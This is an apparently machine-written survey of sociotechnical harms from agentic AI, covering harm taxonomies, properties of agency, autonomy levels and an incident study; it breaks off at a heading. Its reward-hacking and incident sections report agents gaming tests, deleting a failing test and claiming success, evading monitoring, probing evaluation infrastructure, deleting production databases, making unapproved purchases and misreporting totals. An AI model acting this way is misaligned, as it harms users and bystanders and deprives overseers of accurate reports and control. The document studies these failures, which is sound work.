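# Sociotechnical Harm Analysis of Agentic AI Systems

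## Agents, sociotechnical systems and kinds of harm

Sociotechnical harm analysis is the study of how a technology and its social setting combine to harm people. Researchers have begun to apply it to agentic AI systems, or agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on the world through tools, with limited human direction. People use agents to write and run software, search and summarise research, and handle email and office paperwork. A person still has to decide what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may act on the same mistake, for example by sending a payment, before anyone can review it. The damage depends on the software and also on who gave the agent access to the account, who checks its work and who can object.

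A developer builds the agent, a deployer puts it to work in an organisation or product, and a user gives it tasks. One company may do all three. An affected third party is someone who neither deployed nor instructed the agent but is affected by its actions. One example is a job applicant whose letter a company's agent reads and sorts.

### From an instruction to an action

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, the model can read a photographed receipt but cannot file it. The scaffold is the ordinary software that gives the model information, stores its memory and carries out its actions. Engineers often call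 the scaffold a "harness", which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as the scaffolding around a model.

The scaffold works in a loop, which *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes for the United Nations University. It first assembles the model's input from the employee's request, the deployer's standing instructions (for instance, to flag anything over a hundred dollars) and a description of the tools, or services, the agent can use, here a shared drive and the company's expense system. The model replies with a plan to transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and the vendor, pick a category and submit the claim. It then produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, which has no outside effect until the scaffold runs the tool. The scaffold checks the call against the agent's permissions, which users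 of Anthropic's products can set to always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. If the call passes, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and starts the next round.

In Anthropic's example, the expense system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The model has no information about the cap, so the agent pauses and asks the employee whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. When the employee agrees, the agent reads the policy, revises its plan and continues. It can resume the task because the scaffold has kept a history of the earlier rounds, which is the agent's memory. On long tasks, the history outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the scaffold replaces older parts with a summary, which may drop a detail that matters later. Many scaffolds also keep instruction files that carry over between sessions.

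The employee gave the agent a goal and let it decide how to reach it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one of four properties for judging how agentic a system is.

A better scaffold can improve an agent as much as a better model can. In an early demonstration cited by Liu, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, solved 48.1% of a set of programming exercises when it answered once and 95.1% when the scaffold let it work in repeated rounds, beating the stronger GPT-4 answering once. Liu concludes that evaluations of agents have to test the model and the scaffold together. Anyone looking for the source of a harm also has to examine both. Somebody at the company chose the hundred-dollar threshold, and somebody decided how much of the shared drive the agent could read. Anthropic similarly notes that attackers can exploit even a well-trained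 model through a tool with too much access.

### Coal mining and the word "sociotechnical"

The idea that a machine and the organisation of work around it form a single system is older than AI. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) dates it to 1949, when the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London began field studies in British coal mines. Productivity in the newly nationalised industry was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Miners were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Most pits used the "longwall" method, in which a large workforce advanced along a long face of coal in a fixed cycle of shifts. Managers had split the cycle into single-task jobs and left supervisors to coordinate them.

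Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training at the Institute, went back to the colliery where he had worked and found a new seam organised differently. Small groups there swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with little supervision. Absence and accidents were low, and output was high. The regional coal board refused to let the research continue. According to Trist, it feared losing power to self-governing groups and objected to any mention of the new seam in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951), which analysed the conventional system. Trist proposed that a workplace is a "socio-technical system" made up of people and equipment, and that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on how well the two fit together.

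Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, later tested this by comparing two coal faces at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and its own pay account. On the "composite" face, 41 men shared all the tasks and a single pay account. The conventional groups had little reason to care about the next shift. Cuttermen, whose pay depended on the yards they cut, left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers, whose pay depended on tonnage, gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the men who moved the conveyor. Extra work that one group had made for another took up a quarter of all working time on the conventional face and almost none on the composite face.

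After adjusting for differences in coal and haulage, Trist and colleagues estimated that the conventional face reached 78% of its potential output and the composite face 95%. Men on the conventional face missed 20.0% of their shifts, against 8.2% on the composite face. The comparison covers one pair of coal faces, and the researchers claim to have established only the direction of the effect. They expected the best conventional faces to outperform the weakest composite ones. Still, both faces used the cutting machinery, so it can hardly explain the difference between them.

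The term has since widened. In science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other, a sociotechnical system is any combination of technical and social components. For an AI system, this means the technology together with the people, rules, incentives and institutions that determine what it does in practice. The term is central to research on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT). The Association for Computing Machinery runs the field's main annual conference, also called FAccT (FAT* from 2018 to 2020), which invites work from computer science, statistics, law, the social sciences, the humanities and education. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain et al., 2022) already described the area as thriving.

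The Tavistock researchers asked how the work went for the miners and for the mine. FAccT researchers more often ask about the people whom a system scores, ranks or misreads, many of whom never use it themselves. Both questions matter for agents, because agents change the jobs of the staff who work beside them and also act on people outside the organization.

### Five errors of abstraction

Programmers routinely use abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this causes problems when the aim is fairness. Their main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its developer might guarantee that certain score thresholds keep the racial disparity in treatment below some percentage. But judges only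 sometimes follow the scores. If a judge overrides them more readily for one group than for another, the guarantee may be worthless even though the software hasn't changed.

Selbst and colleagues describe five such errors, which they call traps. A company that gave the expense agent to its whole staff could fall into all five.

The *framing trap* is a failure to model the entire system over which a social criterion such as fairness should hold. For example, a developer might measure how accurately an agent sorts receipts but leave out the finance clerk who approves whatever the agent has marked as compliant.

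People fall into the *portability trap* when they move a tool to a setting it wasn't designed for without understanding how it may mislead or do harm there. For example, an agent that handles expenses well for head-office staff with company cards fails for site workers who pay cash and bring back handwritten receipts.

The *formalism trap* is the mistake of treating a mathematical formula as the full meaning of a concept like fairness, which also depends on procedure, context and political argument. The company checks a group fairness metric, which compares how a process treats two groups, and finds that the agent rejects claims from men and women at the same rate. But an employee whose claim was rejected also wants a reason and somebody to appeal to, and the metric doesn't measure whether the company provides either.

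The *ripple effect trap* is the failure to consider how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people already in the system. For example, once the agent files the claims, managers stop reading them and employees learn which wording gets approved.

The last is the *solutionism trap*, the failure to recognise that the best solution may involve no technology. A flat daily travel allowance would remove most of the receipts and most of the need for an agent.

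Selbst and colleagues support their account of these errors with reasoning and with cases from courts, hiring and the history of technology, but they did not measure how often designers make them. They concede that nobody can design for every social contingency. They instead advise drawing the boundary of the analysis around at least one technical element and at least one social element.

### Five classes of harm

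An analyst who has widened the boundary also needs to know which harms to look for within it. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2023) sorts the harms described in earlier research into five classes.

| Class | What happens | Example from earlier research | How an agent might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the subordinate standing of a social group | Searches for first names associated with Black people brought up a larger share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" | An agent that writes case notes describes claimants from one community as untrustworthy |
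| Allocative | A system withholds resources, opportunities or information from marginalised groups in matters that affect their material well-being | Advertisers targeted housing advertisements by race, which left minority home-seekers with fewer options | A recruitment agent drops applicants with career gaps, most of them women who took leave to raise children |
| Quality-of-service | A system fails more often for some groups than for others | Speech recognition had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers | A booking agent misunderstands callers with a regional accent, who have to ring again |
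| Interpersonal | Features of a technology damage relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control | A loan app told a borrower's friends and family about an unpaid debt, and the borrower lost friends and a job | An agent with access to a shared calendar reports one partner's movements to the other |
| Social-system | The development or use of a system has adverse effects on society at large | Failures of financial algorithms led to "flash crashes" | Purchasing agents at many hospitals react to the same rumour and empty the market of a drug |

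The classes came from a scoping review, which maps what a research literature contains. Shelby and colleagues found 85 articles in a database of computing research and another 125 sources through citations and targeted searches, then discarded 38. Two researchers recorded how each of the remaining 172 sources described harm. The team grouped these descriptions into themes and repeated the grouping three times. They also went through drafts with four groups of practitioners and researchers, including product managers, software engineers and ethicists. Definitions of representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm were largely consistent across the literature. The team developed the interpersonal and social-system classes only while sorting the descriptions, so the boundaries of those classes are less clear.

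A single event can belong to several classes. When video software misunderstands a job applicant because of an accent, the applicant suffers a quality-of-service harm and may also lose the job. Shelby and colleagues warn against treating the list as final or using it to total the harm a system does. Their sources were mostly academic, English-language and Western. They stopped collecting sources in July 2022, before language-model agents came into wide use, so the agent examples in the table are illustrations rather than findings.

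### From a harm to its causes

The taxonomy classifies harms by their result, not their cause. Shelby and colleagues class economic loss, such as a refused expense claim, as allocative harm. The model may have misread the handwriting, the scaffold may have dropped an exception to the policy when it summarised the history, or the finance department may have stopped answering appeals. Each cause needs a different remedy, although the employee loses the same amount. Taxonomies of technical failure have the opposite weakness. Shelby and colleagues find that they often give little help in anticipating who or what will be harmed. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in recent surveys of agents. Most concentrate on architecture and applications, and those that discuss ethics or law seldom connect these topics to design decisions.

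A causal explanation needs four parts: a technical property of the agent, a social condition in which the agent works, the harm that results, and the person who bears it. The social condition often involves much more than the individual who used the agent. Chan and colleagues say that economic incentives and company culture are likely to contribute when a system causes harm, and they insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility from people to the machine.

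In the case of the site worker with handwritten receipts, the technical property is that the agent enters the most likely category when it cannot read a line, then carries on. The social condition is that the company has cut the post of the clerk who used to telephone people about odd-looking claims. The expense system refuses the claim, and the worker bears the cost. Either an agent that stopped to ask or a clerk with time to call would have prevented the loss. If the company had given site workers the same cards as head-office staff, the agent would have made the same error, but the company would have borne the cost.

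## The four properties that make a system more agentic

An agent that guesses at an unreadable receipt and submits the expense claim has chosen its own method and acted before anyone checked. Chan and colleagues described four properties of this kind in 2023, when few people outside research had used an agent. They argued that developers don't fully control what their software does, contrary to a common view in writing on accountability. One account they quote describes algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". That description fits a payroll program better than a system that has learned from data how to pursue a goal. They also distinguish agency from bugs, because an agent can cause harm while working as its developers built it.

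Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, with no strict line between agents and other software. A system is more agentic the more it has of each property, especially in combination. The idea draws partly on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study what happens when one party delegates a task to another with different information and incentives. A homeowner who hires a builder, for example, gives up some control in exchange for not having to do the work. Each of the four properties likewise reduces the control that people around the system have.

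*Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions for how to do it. People leave the choice of method to the system. For example, a manager who tells an agent to cut the travel bill has not said whether it may cancel trips that staff have already booked.

*Directness of impact* is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world with no human in between. When the system acts directly, people lose the chance to step in, whereas they can still stop a cancellation that an agent has only drafted.

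*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. This definition covers the system's behaviour and doesn't assume it has desires. People lose the ability to choose how success is measured. A travel clerk trying to save money would still consider how much a trip matters to a client, but an agent that minimises total spending would not.

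*Long-term planning* is the degree to which a system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead. When decisions depend on one another, it can be hard to judge one by itself. For example, an agent planning a business trip might choose a cheap hotel an hour from the client's office, then lose the savings on taxis.

### A search engine and an agent that writes the review

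Chan and colleagues illustrate the scale with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes the text. With a more agentic system, the user gives only the topic and the system does the rest. The user no longer has to say which papers are relevant, but also loses the ability to do so. Chan and colleagues did not rate the two tools on each property, but their definitions suggest the following ratings.

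| Property | Search engine | Agent that writes the review |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: the user supplies every query and decides what to open | High: the user supplies a topic, and the agent chooses the queries, the papers and the structure |
| Directness of impact | Low: nothing happens until the user does something with a result | Medium: nobody steps in during the search, but the user can check the review before relying on it |
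| Goal-directedness | Medium: developers may tune the ranking to a measure such as clicks | Medium to high: more if developers trained the agent to maximise a score, such as raters' approval |
| Long-term planning | Low: each query can stand alone | High: the first papers it finds shape the later searches and the argument of the text |

The two tools differ most in underspecification and planning. If the agent misses a whole school of thought early on, the finished review may not show the gap, and a user who wanted the review because they didn't know the field would have trouble noticing it. Directness would rise to high if the deployer let the agent send its reviews straight to a health agency, which the deployer could do without changing the model.

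### Agency, autonomy and automated decisions

Autonomy, the amount an agent does between points of human involvement, overlaps most with directness of impact. A system can be very autonomous yet have little agency. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, many of which run for long periods without an operator but stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

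Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from automated decision-making, in which algorithms make decisions or carry out policies without human intervention. Fairness researchers have studied such systems for years in courts, health care and public services, and Chan and colleagues expect agents to cause many of the same harms. In their view, agents differ because people give them tasks without low-level instructions, and because the most agentic systems make decisions in an open-ended environment over a long period.

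Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) divide the concept differently. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, they measure "agenticness" by goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. These mostly describe how much a system can do, and the white paper presents agenticness as potentially helpful. Chan and colleagues' four properties describe more of what people have left unspecified or stopped checking, so they are better suited to tracing harm.

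Systems can be agentic to different degrees, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set a cut-off for which products to document, drawing on Chan and colleagues and two later frameworks. To qualify, a product had to work from a high-level instruction, choose its own tools, make at least three tool calls unaided and be able to change things on a computer.

### Reward hacking

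Chan and colleagues predict three classes of harm: systemic and delayed harms, which build up across society; collective disempowerment, in which communities lose control over how they govern themselves; and harms that nobody has identified yet, which would come from behaviour designers did not foresee. Their main example of unforeseen behaviour is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task.

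Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, programmers rewarded a high score and expected the system to complete the course. Instead, it drove off the track and circled endlessly, because circling earned more points. The score had seemed a good measure of racing well, but the programmers had not thought about a part of the game where the system could score highly without doing so. A more capable system is better at finding such flaws in its reward. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which larger models or longer training brought abrupt increases in this behavior, known as reward hacking.

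Coding agents are often rewarded for passing automated tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, describes agents that write code to fit only the tests or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to.

How often models exploit shortcuts depends heavily on the model and the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that evaluates the work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, took one in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a comparison model. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts removed 88% of the exploits without lowering success on the tasks. But models with rates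 near zero on the standard tasks took shortcuts more often on harder versions.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) made sure that the answers could not leak and found the same concentration on hard problems. Nearly every model still looked for them. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's stored files, then the whole disk for a newer copy of the program. Gui attributes this habit to training environments where there was an answer to find.

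Underspecified instructions also seem to leave room for reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), which used a set of programming problems built to detect cheating, found far more of it on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous.

There is less support for the expectation that more capable models would hack more. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it analysed tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests some of the time, with no clear relation to capability. One model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. *EvilGenie* also found no significant trend over time, but left open the possibility that cheating had moved to harder tasks. If so, a company that gives better models harder work may see no less cheating. More recently,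 *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

All of these are tests, but there is also evidence from agents in ordinary use. The most direct comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted a failing test and reported the conversion as complete. A programmer who trusts that report may release software with a fault that the deleted test would have caught, and the fault then affects the people who use the software.

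Users complain more about other problems than about reward hacking. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 1,566 as "overeagerness". Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about sessions that went well, so the collection cannot show how common either problem is.

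### The dispute over the word "agent"

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to spend money, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others. Critics of the word "agent" fear that it also lets all of them blame the software.

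Chan and colleagues argue that people remain responsible for what agentic systems do. They compare this to employment, where a court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents tended to place moral responsibility on developers. They think denying that software can have agency is the greater danger, because people who deny it will not notice when they hand over their own agency.

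In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another, not a property. Ascribing it, they argue, always involves some view of who is accountable for what. On this account, it makes no sense to say that a system's agency is "increasing". They compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research and found that five had no place for accountability. They suspect that companies have an interest in calling their products agentic, because blame can then fall on an opaque model.

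Part of this criticism is right. The same model has a more or less direct impact depending on whether its deployer requires approval for its actions, so directness describes an arrangement between people and software. Treating it as a trait of the software overlooks whoever made that arrangement. But what observers call the system does not affect whether a payment goes out before anyone reviews it.

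Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, extend the complaint to words such as "learning", "trust" and "compliance", which carry assumptions about human beings. They warn of "institutional responsibility laundering", in which talk of an agent that complies or intends draws attention away from the people who configured it. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, where the nearest human takes the blame. One of their examples is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that professed love for a journalist and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could make the model "confused", and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think the word "confused" made it harder to see other remedies, such as software that detects when outputs drift from their usual pattern. They concede they cannot show that different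 words would have led to different engineering.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues' main example is the European Union's AI Act, which bans systems that use "purposefully manipulative" techniques. That wording seems to place the purpose in the software. But the ban can apply even if the provider or deployer did not intend significant harm, which leaves companies less room to escape responsibility than the wording suggests. Lasser-Chere and colleagues also still call the software an agent themselves.

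*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) reports that in health care, developers define agency as multi-step planning and reasoning, while those who deploy the systems in clinics mean the automation of a bounded workflow. Because these definitions differ, developers can say they only sell tools, deployers can point to marketing that promised autonomy, and clinicians are left with the liability. The study calls this an "accountability vacuum". This is a good reason to state a definition openly, as Chan and colleagues did.

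Their comparison with employment is weaker, because it assumes that everyone knows who the employer is. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility for agents' actions is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs, and leaves open whether it should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports on a 2026 brief that found no case law on who is responsible when an agent causes harm, even for a documented case in which an agent deleted a company's entire production database. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but avoiding the word "agent" would not help a court identify which one.

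### Whether anticipation makes agents look inevitable

Chan and colleagues also respond to a charge of techno-determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path and society has to adapt. If agents were inevitable, their developers would be less responsible for them and regulators would have less reason to act.

Most of the pressures Chan and colleagues describe, however, are social, and people can change all of them: profit, military rivalry, scientific prestige and weak regulation. They suggest, for example, barring systems above some threshold of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and health care. They see no contradiction between campaigning for a ban and studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails.

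They admit that such studies may make deployment seem inevitable, and say that careful framing can largely avoid this. That is optimistic, since a company can cite even a carefully framed study of an agent's risks as proof of its own diligence. It would help more if every such study treated not deploying the agent as a real option.

### Whether deployed AI works well enough to worry about

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debates about AI ethics often skip the question of whether a product works. They examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others relied on bad data, lacked a working appeals process or were falsely advertised. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as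 unemployment fraud. One accused man filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji and colleagues call the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature", because it assumes the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. Their taxonomy of failures later appeared in an official review, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

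Chan and colleagues accept that agents will fail and that failures ought to slow deployment, but they expect hype and investment to keep deployment going anyway. Their case for anticipating harm therefore depends only on companies deploying agents, whether or not the agents work well.

"It does not work" is now out of date as a general description of AI. Staufer and colleagues report that by 2025 agents were writing papers that passed academic peer review. Tech Policy Press' *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of Useful AI* sensibly argues that critics can say what models should not do without denying what they can do. Reward hacking also makes it harder to separate AI that fails from AI that works too well. The agent that deleted a failing test had not done its job, but it was competent enough to make the result look finished. Raji and colleagues demand that sellers show a product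 works before anyone relies on it, and this applies to that agent as much as to MIDAS.

### The expectations of 2023

Chan and colleagues expected appreciably more agentic systems even without a technical breakthrough, and they were right. Of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, 24 were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. This happened partly because models improved and partly because developers built new scaffolds around existing ones. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. Timaite and Castelle had predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". Their concern was accountability, and they have a case there, but companies did not wait for accountability before trying agents.

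Directness of impact has increased as well. Staufer and colleagues place browser agents, which operate websites for their users, in the top two of five autonomy levels. Two of the five browser agents they studied, including Perplexity's Comet, give the user no easy way to intervene once a task has started.

Chan and colleagues also expected developers to overcome the technical limitations or ignore them under pressure to deploy. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and only four had safety documentation specific to the agent, though the index cannot show what companies do in private. The forecast that large industrial laboratories would dominate has also held, since nearly all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

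They were too pessimistic about regulation and saw no clear prospect of it in the near future. The EU's AI Act is now in force, and in May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and five allied agencies published the first multinational guidance on agentic AI.

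## How the amount of delegated work changes the way agents fail

In 2023, Chan and colleagues mostly had to predict how agents would fail. By 2026, public databases held hundreds of reports of failures in deployed systems, from chatbots to coding agents that work alone for hours. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used these reports to study what changes when people delegate more work. They found the same 12 kinds of failure whether a person took part in every step or left the agent to carry on, but the failures took different forms.

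### Levels of autonomy

Engineers ranked degrees of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role.

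They illustrate the scale with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. At level 1, the user is an *operator* who runs the searches and reads the reports, while the agent suggests queries and writes summaries on request. At level 2, the user is a *collaborator* who edits the agent's plan, does part of the work and can take over at any time. At level 3, the agent leads and the user is a *consultant* who can comment or pause the work but may have no way to take control directly. At level 4, the user is an *approver* who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a risky step. At level 5, the user is an *observer* and the agent makes all the decisions.

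Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

News reports rarely contain enough detail to place an incident on a five-level autonomy scale, so Wang and colleagues used two levels. At low autonomy, the user is involved in each contribution the system makes. At high autonomy, the agent makes decisions and acts on them, while the user delegates the task, approves proposals or observes the results.

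### How the researchers chose 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which summarise media reports of harm and controversy involving AI. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records that the repositories had tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates.

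The team then read the reports behind each record and excluded 255. It excluded 135 because the system was not an agent by its definition, 52 because the system had not caused an actual failure or harm, and 68 because the problem had not arisen between the system and the people using or encountering it. The remaining 695 incidents date from 2016 to 2026.

To check their judgements, two researchers classified samples independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people agree on everything. Kappa was 0.85 for deciding which of 50 records to include. For a fifth of the final incidents, it was 0.95 for the level of autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the 12 failure modes.

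They also examined 280 of the 2,775 records that their searches had not returned, and found that 23 of them (8.2%) belonged in the study. If that share holds for the rest, the searches missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as the study contains. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, so the omissions probably affect the counts more than the list of failure modes.

### The 12 failure modes

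To build the list, two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team then revised the groups over more than 16 rounds and sorted them into three stages, adapted from earlier design guidelines. *During interaction* covers the period when the agent is still working and the user might still change the outcome. *When wrong* covers whether people notice an error, stop it and repair the damage. *Over time* covers changes that build up through repeated use.

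Of the 695 incidents, 453 involved low autonomy and 242 involved high autonomy. An incident can involve several failure modes, so the columns add up to more than these totals.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it is acting | 63 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether a human checked it | 184 | 40 |
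| During interaction | Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than users understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
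| When wrong | No timely intervention | People can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it taking effect | 6 | 54 |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or pass the task to a human, without success | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action, correct the result or get a remedy | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or from what the user now wants | 43 | 13 |
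| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission that users gave for one purpose extends to others | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage themselves | 49 | 5 |

Boundary violations appear in 38% of the incidents at each level of autonomy. The largest difference is in "no timely intervention", which appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others. In one of these cases, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in roughly nine seconds.

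For each failure mode, Wang and colleagues compared the low-autonomy incidents with the high-autonomy ones. At low autonomy, limited visibility usually meant that the user missed a single action. For instance, an Amazon Alexa speaker sent a couple's private conversation to one of the husband's employees, and the couple found out only when the employee told them. At high autonomy, the user might be unable to follow a whole series of actions. One user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop couldn't see which files it was removing and lost a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs.

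Undetected errors also spread further. At low autonomy, the consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report containing invented references, which an outside academic noticed after publication. At high autonomy, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users.

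Harmful actions are harder to repair than false statements. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the claim came back three days after its removal. That failure was serious, but a lasting correction was possible in principle. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member, who had never used the agent, from a waiting list and then could not restore their place.

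Dependency changes differently. Most of the low-autonomy cases involve emotional attachment to a chatbot, which requires only repeated conversation. The high-autonomy cases include a Tesla driver who had regularly used the Autopilot driver-assistance system for months. On his fatal trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes the system was engaged.

### A headshot and a dozen eggs

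Two boundary violations show the change most clearly. Business Insider reported that Rona Wang, an MIT student, uploaded a photo of herself to the image generator Playground AI in July 2023 and asked for "a professional linkedin profile photo". The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more 'professional.'* (2023) reports that the result gave her paler skin and blue eyes and, she said, made her look Caucasian. She had not asked for either change. The picture was insulting, but she saw it before anyone else did and could decide what to do with it.

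In a column reprinted by the NZ Herald, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking OpenAI's Operator agent in early 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It needed his logins for grocery services, and he didn't think about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. A few minutes later, while Fowler was away from his computer, his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had exceeded his instructions by buying eggs for $13.19, and tips and fees brought the total to $31.43. It then reported the total as $19.68.

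Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that this safeguard had failed and said it was investigating why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". ChatGPT's later agent mode relies on a similar safeguard, according to AARP, and lets the user interrupt and take over the browser. Wang and colleagues instead suggest restricting what the agent can do. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, the same request would have produced a list of eggs.

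The case also shows a disagreement about what autonomy is. Feng and colleagues classify agents by their design, so they place Operator at level 2, where the user is a collaborator. Wang and colleagues classify incidents by what people were doing when the failure occurred, so they count the purchase as high autonomy. Fowler had walked away, which changed his role from collaborator to observer. Wang and colleagues describe autonomy as fixed at deployment, but this case suggests that users can change it without adjusting any settings.

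Some boundary violations harm people who never delegated anything. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, submitted a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The Decoder reported that the person running the agent later said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. He had kept the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected his own files but didn't protect Shambaugh.

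### The Replit database deletion

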